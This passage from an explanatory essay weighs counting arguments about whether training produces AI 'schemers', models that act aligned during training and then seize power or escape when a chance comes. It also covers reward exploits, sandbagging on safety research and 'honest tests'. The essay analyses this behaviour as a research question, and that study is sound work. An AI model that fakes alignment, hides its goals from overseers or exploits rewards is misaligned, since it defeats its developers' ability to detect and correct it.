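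One way to make the hazy argument more precise is to average two measures. In a later reply to critics, Carlsmith imagines that Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if we weight restaurants equally and 33% if we weight cuisines equally. If we think both measures are equally plausible, the average is 62%.

Carlsmith sorts high-scoring models into four kinds, one of which is schemers. If schemers vastly outnumber the rest, weighting every model equally gives a probability of almost 100% for schemers, weighting every kind equally gives 25%, and the average of the two is about 62%. The average stays about 62% whether schemers outnumber the rest by a factor of $2^{100}$ or $2^{1000}$, but it rises to 75% if we merge the three kinds of non-schemer into one. The hazy argument is therefore less sensitive than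 the strict one to the size of the count, but it still depends on how we divide the possibilities.

### The claim that counts are no evidence

Belrose and Pope's essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects both the strict and hazy versions of the counting argument. The strict version has the same form as their parody about overfitting. In their hazy parody, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to overfit and still do well in training, so we should take overfitting seriously unless we know why training would avoid it. Many researchers once found this argument appealing, but its conclusion turned out to be false. Belrose and Pope say that the hazy argument about schemers also relies on the principle of indifference, applied to an ill-defined set of "ways" a model could develop. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

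Carlsmith replied that it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before the evidence came in. He also doubts that we can learn much about schemers from that evidence. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob went golfing last week. Counting venues would have led us to predict a movie, but Carlsmith isn't sure that this wrong prediction should change our guess about the restaurant very much.

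We can check this with the two measures above. Suppose we start out thinking Bob is equally likely to pick individual places at random or types of place at random. Golf has a probability of 9% under the first hypothesis and 33% under the second, so the news lowers the probability of the first from 50% to 21%. The probability of Chinese food falls noticeably, from 62% to 46%, but it is still the most likely choice.

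The evidence from overfitting is much stronger than the evidence from one game of golf. A single network that got most of the unseen sums in the addition task right would almost rule out the hypothesis that training picks at random among the functions that fit. If we thought training chose goals the same way it chooses functions, we would have to give up the argument from counting goals too.

But dropping the count doesn't bring the estimate down to 0.1%. Treating the cuisines as equally likely gives 33% in the restaurant example, and doing the same with Carlsmith's four kinds of model gives 25%. A critic can reject those figures because they depend on indifference too, but then needs some other reason for a low number. Belrose and Pope briefly mention a few. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make the chains of reasoning that scheming requires hard to implement.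 Networks are also biased toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices a real chance to escape.

These are claims about the weight that training gives to schemers. Carlsmith welcomes such claims, and says that if they hold up, it matters much less whether counting is a good way to reason without them. He hasn't yet heard an account of training's biases that explains why networks generalize and clearly excludes schemers. A bias toward simplicity is the obvious candidate, but schemers may have simple goals.

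Turner agrees with Belrose and Pope that the argument provides essentially no evidence, but he attributes this to the choice of what to count. He thinks a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of a network's parameter space leads to scheming, which means estimating how many ways a network can implement each function. Nobody can do this for future networks and tasks. His conclusion covers only models that developers pretrain on large datasets and then adjust with human feedback, not systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. He offers no positive argument that alignment is easy.

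Part of the dispute is about the words "no evidence". One reader thought the hazy argument was weak but not worthless, and one of the essay's authors replied that it's fine to say "no evidence" when the amount is negligible. Another participant suggested that counting arguments are very slight evidence *against* scheming, because people would probably have found better arguments by now if scheming were a real danger.

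### Does every reasonable measure agree?

Some defenders of counting accept that they need a measure but deny that the choice matters. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one of them argues that AIs end up caring about something other than human values under every measure that seems reasonable. "Most goals are misaligned" would then be true whichever of those measures is used.

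An opponent in the same discussion points out that we can't just count wrong answers when some answers are much more probable than others. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its bias is close to 60%. About 94% of the possible values lie outside the range from 57% to 63%, but the data make all of them unlikely. The opponent also asks why the argument doesn't rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction training. A defender could answer that being close is good enough for a coin but may not be for the goals of a very powerful AI. Choosing a measure wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about which goals count as misaligned.

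Another critic compares counting goals to reading areas off a map. On the Mercator projection, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, though Africa is about 14 times larger. Describing a future AI by its goals flattens something very complicated onto a simpler space, which can stretch some regions and shrink others. Two people can then disagree about which region is bigger because they are using different maps.

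A commenter replied that this only moves the problem to the choice of space. We could spread our uncertainty over many spaces, and in almost all of them, minds that value human happiness don't take up a large share. The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objections.

The critic is right about "almost none", but a claim about *every* measure in a stated family doesn't require anyone to say how likely each measure is. If each measure gives exploits at least half the weight of the high-scoring behaviors, so does any mixture of them. In the ten-move game, equal weight on strings, a uniform $p$ and the two constant policies give exploit shares of 99.2%, 73% and 50%, so the share is at least 50% however we mix them. If we add the starting policy with $p=0.95$, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.02%. "Almost every measure" would still be true of a long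 list with that one exception, but the exception might be the measure that describes the actual training.

So the argument depends on which measures we rule out as unreasonable. The commenter expects friendly goals to be common only if someone builds a lot of specific information into the measure. They imagine a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with a quadrillion layers and every possible setting of its weights. Some settings would produce a superintelligent AI, but almost none of those AIs would be friendly. The critic finds this a more reasonable starting point than a count of goals, but notes that legs are also rare by this kind of count. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as smart as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution has produced many animals with legs.

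Training also adds a lot of specific information. Gyges emphasizes that it uses human-produced data and starts from existing systems. Gyges gives the example of van Rooij and coauthors, who argued in 2024 that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, partly because even a 15-minute conversation has about $10^{270}$ possible situations. Almost all possible sentences in such a conversation are nonsense that no sensible algorithm would produce. This doesn't show that training adds the *right* information about human values, but we can't determine whether it does using a measure that leaves out the training data.

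The critic would rather not assign a probability when we know so little about the process. The commenter responded with a bet, to be settled in a separate world where we only learn what happened. We get a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spares everyone and pay one cent if it doesn't. Anyone who accepts must think survival is more likely than 1 in 100 billion. The critic would take some bets but becomes more reluctant as the odds approach 50/50. This amounts to holding a range of probabilities, which a count could still narrow.

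### When a count should change an estimate

The identity from the start makes it possible to say when a count is evidence. The odds of X against Y are the ratio of their numbers times the ratio of their average weights. Let $R$ be the base-2 logarithm of the first ratio and $W$ that of the second, so that

$$\log_2(\text{odds})=R+W.$$

Suppose we know $R$ but not $W$, and our best guess about $W$ is $a-bR$. The number $b$ says how much of any lead in numbers we expect the weights to cancel. Our best guess about the odds is then

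$$\log_2(\text{odds})\approx a+(1-b)R.$$

If $b=0$, each doubling of the count doubles the odds. If $b=1$, the count makes no difference.

In a fair lottery, $b=0$. If a machine draws one of 1,000 tickets, and we know from how it works that each ticket is equally likely, then the average weights are equal however we group the tickets, and the odds against any one ticket are 999 to 1.

Carlsmith's reply includes a harder case. A town has 1,000 people, and one is a murderer. The probability that it's Mortimer P. Snodgrass seems to be about 1 in 1,000, although nobody drew the murderer at random, and Carlsmith thinks critics of indifference need to explain why. One explanation is that we know something about murder. If 900 of the residents are right-handed, 9 to 1 is a sensible guess at the odds that the murderer is right-handed, because handedness presumably has little to do with murder. If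 100 of the residents are toddlers, we don't think there's a 10% chance that the murderer is a toddler. We use the count only when we have reason to think the two groups have similar average probability weights.

Overfitting is close to the other extreme. In the calculation about memorizing programs, each arbitrary bit doubled the number of programs and halved the weight of each, so $b=1$ exactly. The ten-move game falls in between. Lengthening it to 20 moves under a uniform $p$ multiplied the exploits' lead by 1,024 but raised the exploit odds only from 2.75 to 5.25, so the weights canceled more than 90% of the increase on the logarithmic scale.

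Sometimes we can bound the cancellation without knowing the exact weights. Suppose a policy in the ten-move game plays B with a fixed probability $p$, and we know only that $p$ is at most 0.69. The exploit share of high-scoring games falls as $p$ rises, but it is still 55% at 0.69. Exploits are therefore the majority of high-scoring games whatever probabilities we assign to the allowed values of $p$.

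Nobody has a limit like this for schemers. Carlsmith supposes, as an illustration, that there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) schemer-like goals for every goal of any other kind. If no goal could have more than a million times the weight of another, schemer-like goals would still have at least $10^{24}$ times the total weight of the others. But Valle Pérez and colleagues' small network, with seven inputs, seems to give functions weights that span 39 orders of magnitude. If the weights of goals vary as much, schemer-like goals could outnumber the others by $10^{30}$ to one and still not have most of the weight.

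Carlsmith uses the example to make a similar point about training. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 extra steps would overcome the lead, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. This assumes that something in training favors cutting the schemers first, and the score doesn't do that if they score exactly as well as the others.

Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that schemers have to do might lower their average weight. In a rough calculation, he supposes that a model has fewer than 10,000 steps of computation per input and that a schemer uses ten of them to work out that it should do well in training. That is about 0.1% of its computation, while a simpler goal might save it at most 0.0001% of its parameters. He guesses that the extra reasoning has the larger effect, so that the average weight of schemers would be lower,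 but he doesn't know whether either effect is large enough to matter.

How much the weights cancel also depends on why there are so many schemer-like goals. Training may first give a model a general habit of pursuing some long-term goal, with accidents then determining which goal it is, as in Byrnes's example of the unfinished goal. In that case, a longer list of goals would only divide the probability of that habit among more goals, so $b$ is close to 1.

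The other possibility is that each goal is a separate place where training could stop. Carlsmith considers a version where training moves a model to the nearest goal that earns full reward, and schemer-like goals are so common that one is probably close by. The count matters here, but perhaps less than we might expect. If goals were scattered evenly through a space with $d$ dimensions, having $N$ times as many would divide the typical distance to the nearest one by $N^{1/d}$. With $N=2^{100}$, that halves the distance in 100 dimensions but reduces it by only 7% in 1,000 dimensions. Carlsmith also notes that early training may have moved the model toward the intended goal or toward reward before it understood enough to scheme.

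### Exploits can be sampled, but schemers hide

We often don't need this reasoning for exploits. Beigi and colleagues needed only a sample of programs and a complete set of tests to label it, and any prior belief about the number of possible exploits soon stopped mattering. For example, if a model that has learned an exploit would use it in 1% of its answers, 500 clean answers lower the odds that the model has learned it by a factor of about 150.

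With schemers, the same kind of evidence may tell us nothing. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{non-schemer}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})}\times\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{schemer})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{non-schemer})},$$

where the record is everything the model did in training. If a schemer would do exactly what a non-schemer with the intended goal does, the last ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they started after ten episodes or ten million. Any mistake in the starting odds therefore stays in the answer. This is why the choice of measure has caused so much more argument about schemers than about boats that drive in circles.

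*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of motivation that could all earn the highest possible reward. An AI could seek reward or something closely tied to it, be a schemer, or have a *kludge*, a collection of narrower motivations that together produce high-scoring behavior. We can't tell from the score alone which kind training has produced. One commenter objected to an argument based on the greater number of schemers, saying that counts are only valid with a discussion of what networks are inclined to learn.

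Kludges also cast doubt on the count itself, because it assumes that non-schemers need fairly specific goals. Suppose a model faces 20 kinds of task, and on each, any of four narrow motivations would earn full reward. There are $4^{20}$ combinations, about a trillion, and none needs to involve a plan to gain power. There may still be more schemers than kludges, but showing that would require counting both.

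Goals are also harder to list than behaviors. Belrose and Pope borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at little black dots. Where the black dots are usually flies, both aims produce the same snaps and feed the frog equally well, and we can invent any number of similar aims. Fodor thought there had to be a right answer. Belrose and Pope treat goals as descriptions of behavior, and think a system is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters if it behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet.

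If they are right, we should count the different ways a system could behave after training, and aims that never lead to different behavior count as one. Carlsmith objects that some goals are more than descriptions of behavior. Someone who buys a flight because they want to go to New York has that goal in mind and reasons from it, and Carlsmith thinks an AI could have goals in the same sense. A schemer's goal would also eventually affect its behavior, when it gets a good opportunity to take power, but that opportunity may never come up in training.

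Real schemers might not be perfect imitators. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that they may hold back on safety research, or mistake a trap for a real opportunity and reveal themselves. Developers can also run "honest tests", credibly offering a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that only wants reward should accept, while one that wants to keep its influence should refuse, because accepting would prompt the developers to change it. But a model with the intended goals would probably refuse too, so a refusal doesn't distinguish it from a schemer.
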